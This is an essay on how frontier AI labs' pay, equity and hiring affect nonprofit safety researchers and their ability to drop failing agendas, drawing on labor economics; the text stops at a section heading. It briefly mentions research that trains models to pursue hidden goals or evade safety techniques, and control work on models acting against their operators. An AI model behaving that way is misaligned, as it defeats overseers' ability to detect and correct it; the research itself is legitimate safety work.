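# Frontier AI companies' demand for safety researchers and its effect on nonprofit research

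## What an outside option is and how it bears on research lock-in

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each employs people to make its models more capable and researchers to make them safe. Much of the safety work is empirical safety research, which uses experiments on trained models rather than mathematical or conceptual work. For example, a team might train a model to pursue a hidden goal and then test whether other researchers can detect it.

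Some nonprofits do the same kind of research. METR measures how much AI systems can do without human help, and Redwood Research designs safeguards meant to hold even when a model works against the people running it. These organizations depend mainly on philanthropic grants and pay their staff in salary. The labs usually pay higher salaries and add equity, meaning company shares or rights to them.

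AI companies and nonprofits recruit safety researchers from the same small pool. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to *Have we already lost*, an April 2026 post on LessWrong, if stronger researchers count for more, Anthropic was probably already the largest employer of safety talent in 2024 and clearly had a majority by 2026. This is one observer's impression, and safety talent is hard to measure. Still, a nonprofit researcher with the right skills can reasonably see a job at an AI company as a real prospect, which may affect her work even if she never applies.

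### Two kinds of lock-in

A research agenda is a set of questions and methods that a person or group pursues over years. *Have we already lost* lists several ambitious agendas that have yet to pay off in a big way, including singular learning theory, which applies a branch of statistics to how neural networks learn. People still work on it, which can be reasonable if the potential payoff is large enough to justify years of effort despite long odds. It becomes a problem when people continue for some other reason.

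Individual lock-in occurs when a researcher stays with an agenda because she would lose too much by leaving it, rather than because it still looks best. She may have spent years on methods that nobody else uses, or built her whole reputation on the agenda. Organizational lock-in occurs when an organization keeps an agenda for the same kind of reason, whether or not its individual staff could switch to another.

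An organization can be locked into a line of research even when everyone on its staff has a good outside option. Suppose a nonprofit of ten people has spent four years on one method for reading a model's internal states. Any of the ten could get a lab job within a few months. But the nonprofit has a three-year grant for that method, its software is built around it, and funders know the nonprofit only for this work. If two researchers lose faith in the method and leave, the director advertises for two people who know it, and the work continues as before.

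### When a researcher stays

An outside option is the best alternative a worker could take on leaving the present job, whether or not she takes it. She stays as long as

*w* + *v* ≥ *A* − *c*

where *w* is her present pay and *v* is the value she puts on everything else about the job, such as her colleagues, her freedom to choose topics and her belief that the work matters. *A* is the value of the best alternative, with pay and everything else counted in the same way. The cost of moving, *c*, covers things like relocating, preparing for interviews and abandoning half-finished projects.

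Suppose, in made-up units, that a nonprofit pays a researcher 100 and she values the rest of the job at 120. A lab offers her 300, but she subtracts 60 because she dislikes the secrecy there and worries about speeding up the technology, and another 30 for the move. The nonprofit job is worth 220 to her and the lab job 210, so she stays. She would leave if the lab raised its offer by 20. A colleague with the same job and offer but none of her misgivings would already have left.

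Two people with the same job offer can have very different outside options. Labor economists measure options more broadly than by offers alone. In *Outside Options in the Labour Market*, Caldwell and Danieli (2024) built an index of workers' options that reflects their skills, preferences and commuting costs. They estimated it from how narrowly similar workers cluster in particular types of job. In German data, differences in options explained 20% of the earnings gap between men and women.

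A researcher weighs her outside option as she believes it to be. Standard models assume that workers know what other firms would pay them, which economists had left largely untested. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* compared administrative records with German employees' estimates of how their wage would change if they moved to their next-best employer. A nonprofit researcher who has never applied to a lab is also guessing at *A*, and her guess may be much too high or much too low.

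The inequality determines only whether she leaves. An outside option can also change behavior when nobody uses it, as a bargaining experiment from 1994 shows. *Gaming with Fairness*, by Zwick and Mak, describes how Weg and Zwick had pairs of people divide $20 by taking turns making offers. Each round of delay cost one player $2.00 and the other only 10 cents, which put the first in a weak position. In half of the setups, either player could also quit, leaving both with nothing from the $20. The weak players quit in only 4 of 108 games, but the strong players asked for less because the weak players could quit. When the strong player made the first offer and both sides had some practice, the strong player took at least 80% of the money in 59% of games without the option to quit and in none of the games with it.

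### Two accounts of the bargain

How much an unused outside option is worth depends on how bargaining works, and economists have two standard accounts of this. Suppose a researcher and a nonprofit together create a surplus of 100 if she stays. If she had nowhere else to go, they would split it equally and she would get 50.

On one account, here called the threshold account, the option matters only when it beats her current share of 50. If she could get 40 elsewhere, she still gets 50, because both sides know she wouldn't leave for less. If she could get 70 elsewhere, her threat to leave is real, and the nonprofit has to match the 70 but has no reason to go higher.

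The other account treats the outside option as a fallback. Each side gets what it would have if the talks failed, plus half of whatever staying together adds. If her outside option is worth 40, staying adds 60, so she gets 40 plus half of 60, or 70. If it is worth 70, staying adds 30, so she gets 85.

| Option elsewhere | Her share, threshold account | Her share, fallback account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
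| 40 | 50 | 70 |
| 70 | 70 | 85 |

If her outside option is worth *b*, her share is the larger of 50 and *b* on the threshold account, and 50 + *b*/2 on the fallback account. The accounts disagree most about mediocre options, which add nothing to her share on the threshold account but raise it on the fallback account. Between 50 and 100, a further increase of 10 in the option matters more on the threshold account, where it raises her share by 10, than on the fallback account, where it raises her share by only 5. Once the option exceeds 100, no division can keep her, and she leaves on either account.

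The case for the threshold account depends on which threats are credible. Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, give the example of General Motors and its union. Neither side seriously considers parting for good, but each can hold out, so the union saves up strike funds, the company stockpiles cars, and the deal depends on who suffers more from delay. In their model, a job-seeker who gets a poor offer from an employer does better to make a counteroffer than to walk away, so a modest change in what she could get elsewhere has little effect on the wage. It still has some effect because the job might vanish during the talks. If one refusal were certain to end the talks, the threats would be the same as on the fallback account.

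A researcher already working at a nonprofit can hold out quite comfortably in a negotiation, since she still draws her old salary, but so can the nonprofit, since it still gets her work. A written offer with a deadline from one of the labs therefore gives her much more leverage than a vague mention of them.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) directly tested the two accounts in *An outside option experiment*. Pairs of subjects took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and one player could leave for a fixed payment instead. In some games that payment was too small to be worth taking, and in others it was more than an ordinary share. On the fallback account, every increase in the payment should have shifted the division, whereas on the threshold account only the large payment should have mattered. The threshold prediction performed well compared with the conventional fallback prediction.

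Later experiments gave the threshold account less support. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied outside options together with the cost of delay, the chance of a breakdown and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, although outcomes tended to move in the predicted direction when the conditions changed. Players without an option demanded more than the theory allowed, and players with one seemed to expect this. The effect of the quit move in Weg and Zwick's experiment is also hard to reconcile with the threshold account, which predicts that an option worth nothing will not change the outcome.

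*Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, by Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, examines four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. If being out of work were the fallback in wage bargaining, an extra dollar of benefits should have raised wages by 24 to 48 cents. The estimated increase was less than one cent. This is hard to reconcile with the fallback account, at least when the outside option is unemployment, which few people with a decent job would choose.

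In *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, Caldwell and Harmon used Danish records to find workers whose former coworkers had moved to firms that then started hiring more. Such workers tend to hear about openings. They changed jobs more often, and their wages grew. Their prospects had to improve more for them to change jobs than to get a raise, and the gains in earnings went mostly to the more skilled half. Researchers get the same kind of information from friends who have joined a lab.

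Lachowska, Mas and colleagues, in *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?*, studied how people in Washington State with two jobs fared in their main job when the second one paid better. Across the whole workforce, wages in the main job hardly changed. In the best-paid quarter, wages rose and people were no more likely to quit. In the worst-paid quarter, people quit more often and got no significant raise, as one would expect if their employers post a wage and don't negotiate.

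Researchers with lab-ready skills resemble the best-paid quarter of workers, but their employers may differ from those workers' employers. A nonprofit on a fixed grant, with a pay scale that its funders have seen, may be unable to raise anyone's salary much. In that case, a researcher with a better outside option will either leave or bargain for something other than money, such as the choice of topic, more computing power or a title. This is a tentative inference from ordinary labor markets, but it suggests looking for the option's effects in what nonprofit researchers work on as well as in what they earn.

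### Whose skills travel

Whether a researcher has a good outside option depends on what she has learned. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) distinguishes general training, which raises a worker's productivity at other employers at least as much as at the one that trains her, from specific training, which is worth more where she got it. General skills raise the wage she could earn elsewhere, so her employer must match that wage or risk losing her. Specific skills don't raise her outside wage, but employers try to protect their spending on them by paying somewhat more than she could get elsewhere. Becker's cautionary example was the US military, which paid for general training and then paid the people it had trained less than civilian firms did. Re-enlistment was lower in branches that taught more civilian skills, and well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received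 much of their training in the armed forces.

Experimental machine-learning skill is mostly general in this sense. A researcher at a nonprofit learns to fine-tune language models, write tests for them, run hundreds of jobs on rented chips and tell a real effect from a bug in the code. The labs need people who can do all of this on similar models, for products as well as for safety. If she leaves, she gives up fairly little, mainly the use of what she knows about the nonprofit's own software, funders and habits. Someone who has spent the same years proving theorems within one theory of neural networks would lose more by leaving, because part of that skill is specific to the agenda. In the inequality above, general skills raise *A*, while specific skills mostly add to the value of staying.

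Becker noted that how general a skill is depends on the market as well as on the skill. If one employer dominates, almost anything a worker learns there is in practice specific to that employer, because no rival can bid for it. Only a handful of labs hire many empirical safety researchers. A researcher with skills every lab could use is in a weaker bargaining position if only one lab is hiring, and a more awkward one if they have criticized that lab.

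People make three claims about how the labs' demand for safety researchers affects nonprofit research. The first is that it frees researchers, since someone who can find good work elsewhere has less reason to stick with a failing agenda. The second is that it causes a drain, meaning that nonprofits lose research capacity that new hires do not replace. The third is that it pulls research and judgement toward what the labs want. A researcher who hopes for a lab job has a reason to choose lab-compatible work, which is research that a lab would pay for, could use and would not object to, and a reason to soften public criticism of the companies. All three claims can be true at once. The same person could drop a failing agenda, pick a new topic partly because a lab likes it, and a year later take a job there that leaves her old post empty.

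## What the labs pay, and which researchers could get the job

Base salary is the easiest part of a lab's offer to compare with a nonprofit's, because both publish pay ranges with their job postings. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a posting from March 2026, offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year plus equity for alignment research, which aims to make models pursue the goals that people intend for them. *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a posting from early 2026 by the nonprofit METR, offered $250,000 to $450,000 for similar work. The midpoints are $425,000 and $350,000, so on this rough measure a METR researcher who moved to Anthropic would have gained $75,000 a year in base pay.

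Individual cases could differ a lot from that. The ranges overlap between $350,000 and $450,000, and METR was open to salaries "much higher" than its range for exceptional researchers. A senior person at METR could easily have had a higher salary than a junior one at Anthropic.

OpenAI's pay ranges are close to Anthropic's. OpenAI offers $295,000 to $500,000 for alignment research, $295,000 to $445,000 for misalignment research, and $380,000 to $500,000 for research on the safety of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The range in its May posting, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026), starts at $250,000, as METR's did. All four jobs also come with equity.

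METR has since raised its pay. A later version of its research posting, *Member of Technical Staff*, lists a range of $286,000 to $503,000, as does *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, which was open in August 2026. Anthropic's advertised pay did not rise in the meantime. On June 30 a job board listed Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) at a flat $350,000. The gap between the two organizations was much wider in 2024, when Anthropic offered $280,000 to $600,000 in *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* and METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000.

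| Advertised base pay | 2024 | Early 2026 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment research | $280,000–$600,000 | $350,000–$500,000 | $350,000 |
| METR, research | $158,000–$365,000 | $250,000–$450,000 | $286,000–$503,000 |

The midpoint of METR's range rose by about half over this period, from $262,000 to $395,000. Anthropic's pay is harder to track because the flat $350,000 may be only the bottom of a range, and at some point between the 2024 posting and the March 2026 one, the company advertised the alignment job at $315,000 to $340,000. Such swings probably reflect how many levels of seniority Anthropic combined in one posting more than what it paid any given person. Still, METR has clearly caught up with the labs on salary, or nearly so. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" and matching pension contributions of up to 8% of salary.

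METR's pay is probably near the top for nonprofits in the field. It is one of the best known, and it hires in Berkeley, across the bay from the labs' San Francisco offices, so it competes directly with them for staff. At smaller nonprofits with less money, the gap in base pay is likely to be wider than in any of these figures.

### Shares and the Anthropic listing

METR's promise covers base salaries only. A nonprofit has no shares to give, and shares now account for most of the difference in pay.

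Labs grant equity in two main forms. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, normally the share's value on the day of the grant. Using the option gains the employee the difference between the share's current price and the fixed price, so it is worth using only when the current price is higher. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share at a later date, so it keeps some value as long as the share does. Both usually vest over several years, commonly four, and an employee who leaves early forfeits whatever has not vested.

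Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its employees can sell their shares only when the company or an investor arranges it. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. The amended registration statement, the document that a company must file with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, shows what staff held. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, takes two figures from it: around 1.8 billion options with an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other awards. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) At the offer price of $83, the holdings come to

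1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) ≈ $144 billion

1.1 billion × $83 ≈ $91 billion

or about $235 billion in all.

Most press figures agree with this once it is clear what they count. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the total at $232 billion. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* gives $240 billion, which does not account for what employees must pay to exercise their options. Four days after the listing, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) reported a much larger figure, saying that staff had gained $430 billion overnight. That total probably includes the seven founders. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the options and awards were worth about $277 billion and the founders' shares about $163 billion, for a total of $440 billion. Much of this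 wealth already existed on paper before the listing, since investors had put money into the company in May at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

Reports also differ on how much Anthropic raised and what it was worth, though these differences don't affect the value of an employee's own shares. The widely quoted $81.3 billion is the price of the 980 million shares in the original offering. The banks that ran the sale then used their right to buy another 147 million, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26.0 billion of shares privately, so Anthropic reports $119.5 billion altogether. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counts 13.4 billion shares outstanding, worth $1.1 trillion at $83 each. Fore's valuation of $1.5 trillion would require about 18 billion shares, so it must include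 options and other rights to shares not yet issued.

Employees also can't sell all their shares at once, because Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. A lock-up bars existing holders from selling for a time after a listing, so that a rush of sales does not push down the price. MarketWatch found in the prospectus that non-founder directors and officers, together with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes the limit as 10% of the group's holdings under the lock-up. Other restricted shares are released on four dates between December 15 and February 2. Employees can sell another 35% of their stock after the company reports its 2026 results, and the rest in steps over the next year.

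Someone with $10 million in shares could therefore have sold about $1 million worth on the first day. The value of the rest still depends on the share price, which fell from $111.50 when trading opened on November 19 to $97.17 at that day's close and $88.30 at the next close. Between the two closes, the staff's options and awards lost about $26 billion in value.

Fore reports an average of about $44 million per employee, which is $232 billion divided by 5,300 employees. Most employees have far less. Cameron cites a Hill.com estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If so, the median employee had around $10 million, and those 600 people had at least a quarter of the total. The average may be too high because some of the options and awards could belong to former employees, who are not counted in the 5,300.

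The Jerusalem Post reports nine-figure holdings for almost 300 people who joined in 2023, and holdings of $10 million to $35 million for those who joined in the last two years. The second range looks too high. According to the same article, these recent hires could sell between $500,000 and $1.5 million of stock on the first day. At 10%, that implies holdings of $5 million to $15 million, unless much of their stock had yet to vest. All of these figures are outside estimates, but they consistently show that people's holdings depended heavily on when they joined.

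The average option price of $2.91 shows why. It is about one thirtieth of the $88.30 offer price, so the typical option dates from when the shares were worth very little. A researcher who had received $1.6 million in shares at $2.91 each would have about 550,000 shares, worth about $49 million at the offer price. A researcher who receives $1.6 million in shares at the offer price gets about 18,000. For that grant to grow as much as the earlier one, Anthropic would have to be worth about $32 trillion, more than six times the $5.12 trillion that Fore gives for Apple.

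The windfall thus went to people who joined years ago, when the shares might have ended up worth nothing. A nonprofit researcher who turned down Anthropic in 2023 can now estimate roughly how much money she gave up, but she can no longer take that offer. If she joined now, she would get a new equity grant at today's share price.

### What a researcher hired now might gain

This illustration uses the midpoints of the early-2026 ranges, $425,000 at Anthropic and $350,000 at METR. It also assumes that the lab grants a researcher restricted stock units worth $400,000 a year at the share price on the day she joins. The $400,000 figure is invented, because press estimates for recent hires mix the size of the original grant with the rise in the share price since.

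| Share price after she joins | Lab pay per year | Nonprofit pay per year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | $625,000 | $350,000 | $275,000 |
| Stays the same | $825,000 | $350,000 | $475,000 |
| Doubles | $1,225,000 | $350,000 | $875,000 |

Even if the shares lose half their value, she earns well over one and a half times her nonprofit pay. If they become worthless, her salary is still $75,000 higher than at the nonprofit. Using the $395,000 midpoint of METR's later range reduces each gap by about $45,000, and the middle one becomes $430,000. Only $30,000 of that is salary, so a nonprofit that matched the lab's base pay would still leave most of the gap.

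The form of the grant matters a lot if the share price falls. If the lab granted options to buy shares at today's price instead of stock units, and the price then halved, no one would gain by exercising the options, and the gap would be just the $75,000.

The listing has made new grants more like cash. The lock-up should be over or nearly over by the time most of a new hire's first shares vest, and she can then sell them on the open market, whereas an employee of a private company might wait years for a buyer. The price can still fall before the shares vest. Pau writes in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares of Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, had dropped sharply in the six months after it listed, which hurt employees who had held on to theirs.

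If a lab pays $475,000 a year more than a nonprofit, a researcher stays only if, apart from pay, the nonprofit job is worth at least that much more to her each year than the lab job, after allowing for the cost of the move. Someone who already earns $350,000 may not care much about another $475,000 unless she means to give it away. The money will probably matter more to a researcher who earns $150,000 at a smaller nonprofit and has children in the Bay Area, and her pay gap is also larger.

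Labs can offer researchers more than money. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, top AI researchers say they also care deeply about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach. The article describes elite researchers of all kinds, many of whom build models rather than make them safe, so safety researchers' priorities may differ somewhat.

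Labs have an obvious advantage in computing power and influence. Anthropic's alignment team assesses models before release, and its experiments inform the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models that could be more dangerous. An outside researcher usually gets access to a model later and has to persuade someone at the company to act on her findings. Researchers who want to change how companies handle their models may value this earlier access and influence more than company shares.

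Anthropic tells applicants that it works as one team on a few large efforts and values this over smaller, more specific puzzles. It looks for people who prefer fast collaborative projects to long solo ones. That would suit a researcher whose ideas fit the company's plans, but someone with an unusual agenda would have to give up a good deal of independence, which might be worth more to her than any of the pay gaps in the table.

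### Who could get an offer

Lab pay matters to a researcher only if a lab would hire her. Suppose a lab job would be worth $100,000 a year more to her than her present one, after accounting for everything she would give up. Her expected first-year gain from applying is $50,000 if she has a 50% chance of an offer, but only $2,000 if she has a 2% chance. The smaller gain may not justify several weeks of interview preparation.

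In its alignment posting, Anthropic asks for the skills of an experimenter. Applicants should have significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, as well as some experience with empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety research. Experience with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior, is a plus. All interviews are in Python, the programming language that most machine-learning researchers use. Applicants need a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, but not a doctorate.

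Typical projects include testing the company's safety techniques by training a language model to get around them, and building tools to test prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Researchers at METR and Redwood already do much the same work. METR's hiring reflects this overlap, since its 2024 posting for research scientists listed experience at a frontier lab as a bonus.

Anthropic also prefers applicants for this job to live in the Bay Area, and it expects staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office. A METR employee in Berkeley could take the job without moving. A researcher in another country may need a visa, which the company will try to get but can't secure for everyone. Applicants must also say which teams interest them, and Anthropic won't take an application further if none of those teams is hiring at the time.

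In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship program for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their employers included labs, nonprofits, for-profit safety organizations, think tanks and government bodies. MATS presents the results as a synthesis of impressions and gives no hiring rates. It often describes technical employers as a group, so not every finding applies equally to the labs.

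Employers strongly preferred what MATS calls iterators, people who can quickly run experiments and carry out ideas on an established research agenda. Because experimental skill mostly transfers between agendas, someone who has spent three years at a nonprofit running experiments on language models nearly fits this description, even if the agenda she worked on has made no progress.

When hiring, employers gave the most weight to a reference from someone they trusted who had worked directly with the applicant, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. One complaint was that ordinary academic references carry little information because every professor calls their students brilliant. Some employers found even a three-month fellowship too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

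A nonprofit researcher who works with lab staff may have a better chance of a lab job than her publications suggest, because people there can vouch for her. METR says it worked informally with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety evaluations as early as 2022, and its staff have had many chances since then to show people at the labs how they work. An equally able researcher in a small group far from San Francisco may know nobody whose recommendation a hiring manager would trust.

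Senior people have a further advantage because employers are short of supervisors. Each experienced researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so even a well-funded organization can't take on many beginners and looks instead for people who can set their own direction and contribute from the start. A nonprofit's research lead may therefore be able to choose among several employers, while a first-year assistant there competes with many other talented juniors.

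Nonprofit researchers compete mainly for the labs' research roles, which explore new ideas, rather than production roles, which build those ideas into the systems that customers use. A production engineer has to make a model refuse dangerous requests, for instance, without making it worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS Research, people can't learn this work outside a lab, and it requires senior software skills that usually take years in industry to develop. The labs mostly fill production roles from their own engineering staff. For research roles, specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models, can get an outsider considered. At some large organizations, headcount limits held back hiring even when teams clearly had room for more people.

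A nonprofit researcher's motivation may count in her favor. Axios, citing an unnamed source, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern about people joining for the money rather than the mission. Years at a nonprofit on lower pay are decent evidence that a person cares about the mission. If the labs see them that way, they improve her chance of being hired.

Theorists are in a much weaker position. Someone who has spent five years proving results about idealized agents, or working out the mathematics of how networks learn, may be as able as any experimenter. But she has less to show in a Python interview, and the people who can vouch for her are mostly theorists too. Anthropic tells applicants that it treats AI research as an empirical science. Some theorists already program well, and others could perhaps retrain in a year or two. For those who can't, the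 best alternative may be a university or a financial firm, which would mean leaving safety research. This may weaken the claim that the labs' demand frees people from failing agendas. It can take many years to learn whether a theoretical agenda works, so the people who could most use a way out may be the least likely to get a job at a lab.

Most of the technical organizations that MATS interviewed expect people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, because AI will handle more of the daily work of running experiments. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, added in a reply to readers that the labs still want fast experimenters but admit that AI will largely replace those skills within a few years. They are now looking for fast experimenters who also have excellent judgement about what to try. A theorist with good ideas for experiments might do well,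 particularly if AI systems can write the code for her. MATS had not checked whether the employers' forecasts in its 2024 report were accurate, so the new ones deserve some caution.

### Guessing at the offer

A researcher who has never applied to a lab has to guess whether it would hire her and what it would pay, and evidence from ordinary jobs suggests that people guess badly. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* found that German employees anchored on their current wage when estimating what they could earn elsewhere. Workers whose pay would change by 10% if they moved to their next-best employer expected a change of only 1%. Those at low-paying firms underestimated what other firms paid. Employees who were told what similar workers earned corrected their beliefs and changed their plans for job search and wage negotiation.

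If nonprofit researchers make the same mistake, some of them stay partly because they underestimate how much more they could earn. The effect on base pay is probably small, since anyone can easily look up a salary range. Equity is harder to estimate because the postings mention it without giving an amount, so a researcher has to ask friends at the labs or go through the interviews to learn what she would get. She might well start from her own salary and add far too little.

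She could also overestimate her option. Since November she has read headlines that the average Anthropic employee is worth $44 million, which is many times what a new hire gets. Anchoring on her current pay, as the German workers did, or on the headlines won't help her predict whether she would get an offer. The most reliable way to find out is to apply, which also shows a lab that she might be willing to leave.

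Researchers also have to guess how long lab jobs will remain an option. Axios reports that some AI researchers think the time in which their expertise commands a premium is running out, and worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. A financial adviser to newly rich technology workers said that clients with a lot of equity very often ask what would happen if their luck changed.

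The organizations in the MATS interviews expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and research taste and strategic judgement to become more important. Some lab teams said that AI had already "completely changed" how they work within three years. Senior engineers got more out of the new tools because they could tell when AI-written code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted bad code that somebody later had to rewrite. For senior researchers, the option of a lab job could therefore keep its value or even become more valuable.

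How much a researcher loses by staying at a nonprofit depends heavily on how long she expects the labs to be willing to hire her. At the illustrative pay gap of $475,000 a year, staying another year costs her $475,000 if she believes a lab will still want her whenever she applies. If she believes instead that the labs will stop hiring people like her next year, and that anyone hired before then will keep the job for five years, staying costs her the gap for all five years, or almost $2.4 million. A junior experimenter who takes the warnings about automation seriously therefore has a strong reason to leave soon, even if she would rather spend a few more years at the nonprofit first.

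## Does the option make it easier to leave a failing agenda?

The claim that the labs' demand frees researchers from failing agendas rests on four premises:

1. Staff defend a failing agenda partly because its end would cost them their livelihood.
2. A lab job is open to them whatever becomes of the agenda.
3. They therefore lose one reason to defend it.
4. What staff think of an agenda affects what their organization does with it.

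An experimenter at a nonprofit might spend three years on a method for detecting deception in language models, then have two experiments in a row go badly. If she has nowhere else to go, she may blame the test model and propose a third experiment. If she is confident that a lab would hire her, she risks less by telling her director that the method doesn't work. The director ends the project after hearing this from a few people.

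Nobody seems to have measured whether outside options make safety researchers drop agendas sooner. The evidence comes from other kinds of workers and from what happened at two nonprofits.

### Income and conviction

People also defend an agenda because they believe in it, or because they have built their identity on it. Someone who has argued for ten years that a theory is the field's best hope would find it painful to take that back, whatever her salary. Suppose her reluctance to admit failure is 100 in made-up units, with 30 due to lost income and 70 to lost standing and self-respect. A lab job removes the 30, which leaves most of her motive to keep defending the theory. She may not recognize it as a motive, because to her it feels like being right.

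Financial security could even keep a researcher on an agenda longer. If she gives it a one in five chance of working and has no other prospects, she may switch early to something safer. With a lab job to fall back on, she can keep working on it until the money runs out. A good outside option therefore won't always make people quit sooner, though staying isn't lock-in if the potential benefit justifies the odds.

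### Specialists and the Michigan accident

Only researchers with general skills can move to a lab job regardless of how their agenda turns out. A theorist with few skills that a lab would pay for still depends on her theory for her living, so she has a financial reason to stay with it when it fails.

An accidental repeal in Michigan offers some evidence on how specialists fare when their outside options change. In a non-compete agreement, an employee promises not to work for a competitor after leaving, typically for a year or two. Such agreements had been void in Michigan since 1905. In March 1985 the legislature repealed several old antitrust statutes, including the one that contained this ban. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not cover non-competes at all, and a lawyer who practiced there at the time recalled, "We backed our way into it." Inventors in Michigan therefore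 lost some of their outside options for reasons unrelated to their careers.

In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) compared these inventors with others in ten states that still restricted non-competes, including California, Connecticut and Washington. Their draft tracked 98,468 people who had patented in Michigan or one of those states before the repeal. They counted a job change whenever two of an inventor's successive patents belonged to different employers. To identify specialists, they measured how narrow a range of technologies each inventor worked in and how heavily the inventor's patents cited the employer's own earlier patents.

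The main result of the Michigan study, whose final version came out in 2009, was that job mobility in the state fell by 8.1% relative to the comparison states, according to Marx and Fleming's *Non-compete Agreements*. Marx's *Science Policy Research Report* adds that the effect was about twice as strong for inventors with specialized or firm-specific skills. Marx also notes that patents miss any job an inventor held between two filings, and that the result depends on one state, where something else might have changed at the same time. The study did control for the auto industry, the most obvious alternative explanation.

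The Michigan specialists had other jobs open to them until the law blocked those moves, whereas most AI safety theorists never had a realistic chance of a lab job. But the specialists lost more than generalists did for a reason that also applies to the theorists. A general programmer can find work in an unrelated industry, while nearly all of a specialist's best alternatives are with a few employers who do the same thing. If those employers can't hire her, or don't want to, she has almost no bargaining power.

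The Michigan research also shows that changing employers is different from changing subjects. Marx and Fleming describe interviews with 52 patent holders in speech recognition. Of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs, a quarter left the field, and they reported lower pay and fading skills. No former employer had sued any of them, so they were acting on what they expected an employer to do. In Michigan itself, *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical professionals became more likely to switch industries after the repeal, and that those who switched earned less.

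When the law closed off the nearest jobs, some people moved to new subjects. Opening up nearby jobs could have the opposite effect, letting people keep doing the work they already do. A researcher who believes in an agenda that her nonprofit is about to drop can take it to a lab that still favors it. The labs' demand makes it easier for her to leave an agenda only if they would hire her to work on something else.

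Restricting people's ability to change jobs can still harm research. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) finds, from changes in US state laws, that stricter enforcement of noncompetes led to fewer patents and a real loss of innovation, even though firms invested more in research. This gives some support to letting researchers move freely, but patent counts don't show whether anyone abandoned a bad idea sooner.

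### When the doubters leave

Even if the option makes it easier for individuals to leave a failing agenda, their organization may become more attached to it, because researchers who doubt the agenda are more likely to leave. If 4 of a nonprofit's 10 researchers doubt the agenda and 3 of those 4 take lab jobs, the share of doubters on staff falls from 40% to 14%.

| Who leaves | Doubters among those who stay | Share |
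|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Three doubters | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| Three believers | 4 of 7 | 57% |

The remaining doubter now has six colleagues who think the work is going well. If the director fills the three empty posts with people who applied because they like the agenda, the doubters' share of the staff drops to 10%. The people who left have escaped individual lock-in, but their departure has made organizational lock-in worse.

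The nonprofit may also lose its most persuasive doubters. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that inventors moved to states that didn't enforce non-competes after the Michigan repeal, and that this effect was strongest among the more collaborative inventors and those whose work had more impact. If safety researchers are similar, the doubters who leave first will tend to be the ones whose opinions carried the most weight.

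Doubters can also influence a director without leaving, if she believes they might. Suppose keeping the agenda is worth 50 to her, again in made-up units, mostly because dropping it would mean renegotiating a grant. Keeping each researcher is worth 20. If three doubters could all go to a lab and tell her they will unless the work changes, she would lose 60 by keeping the agenda, so she does better to drop it. If only one of them has a real prospect of a lab job, she would lose only 20, so she keeps it. She also keeps it if all three could leave but are easy to replace, so that she loses only 10 for each.

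This only works if the doubters speak up, and high lab pay makes it easy to leave without doing so. A researcher who leaves for several hundred thousand dollars more a year can cite the money and avoid an awkward conversation about whether her last three years of work achieved anything. The director can also attribute the departure to pay and learn nothing about the agenda. When people leave a nonprofit for a job that pays about the same, the director has more reason to ask what is wrong.

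A grant for one method may bind even a director who shares the staff's doubts. In that case, the staff's opinions matter only if the funder hears them.

### Redwood Research after interpretability

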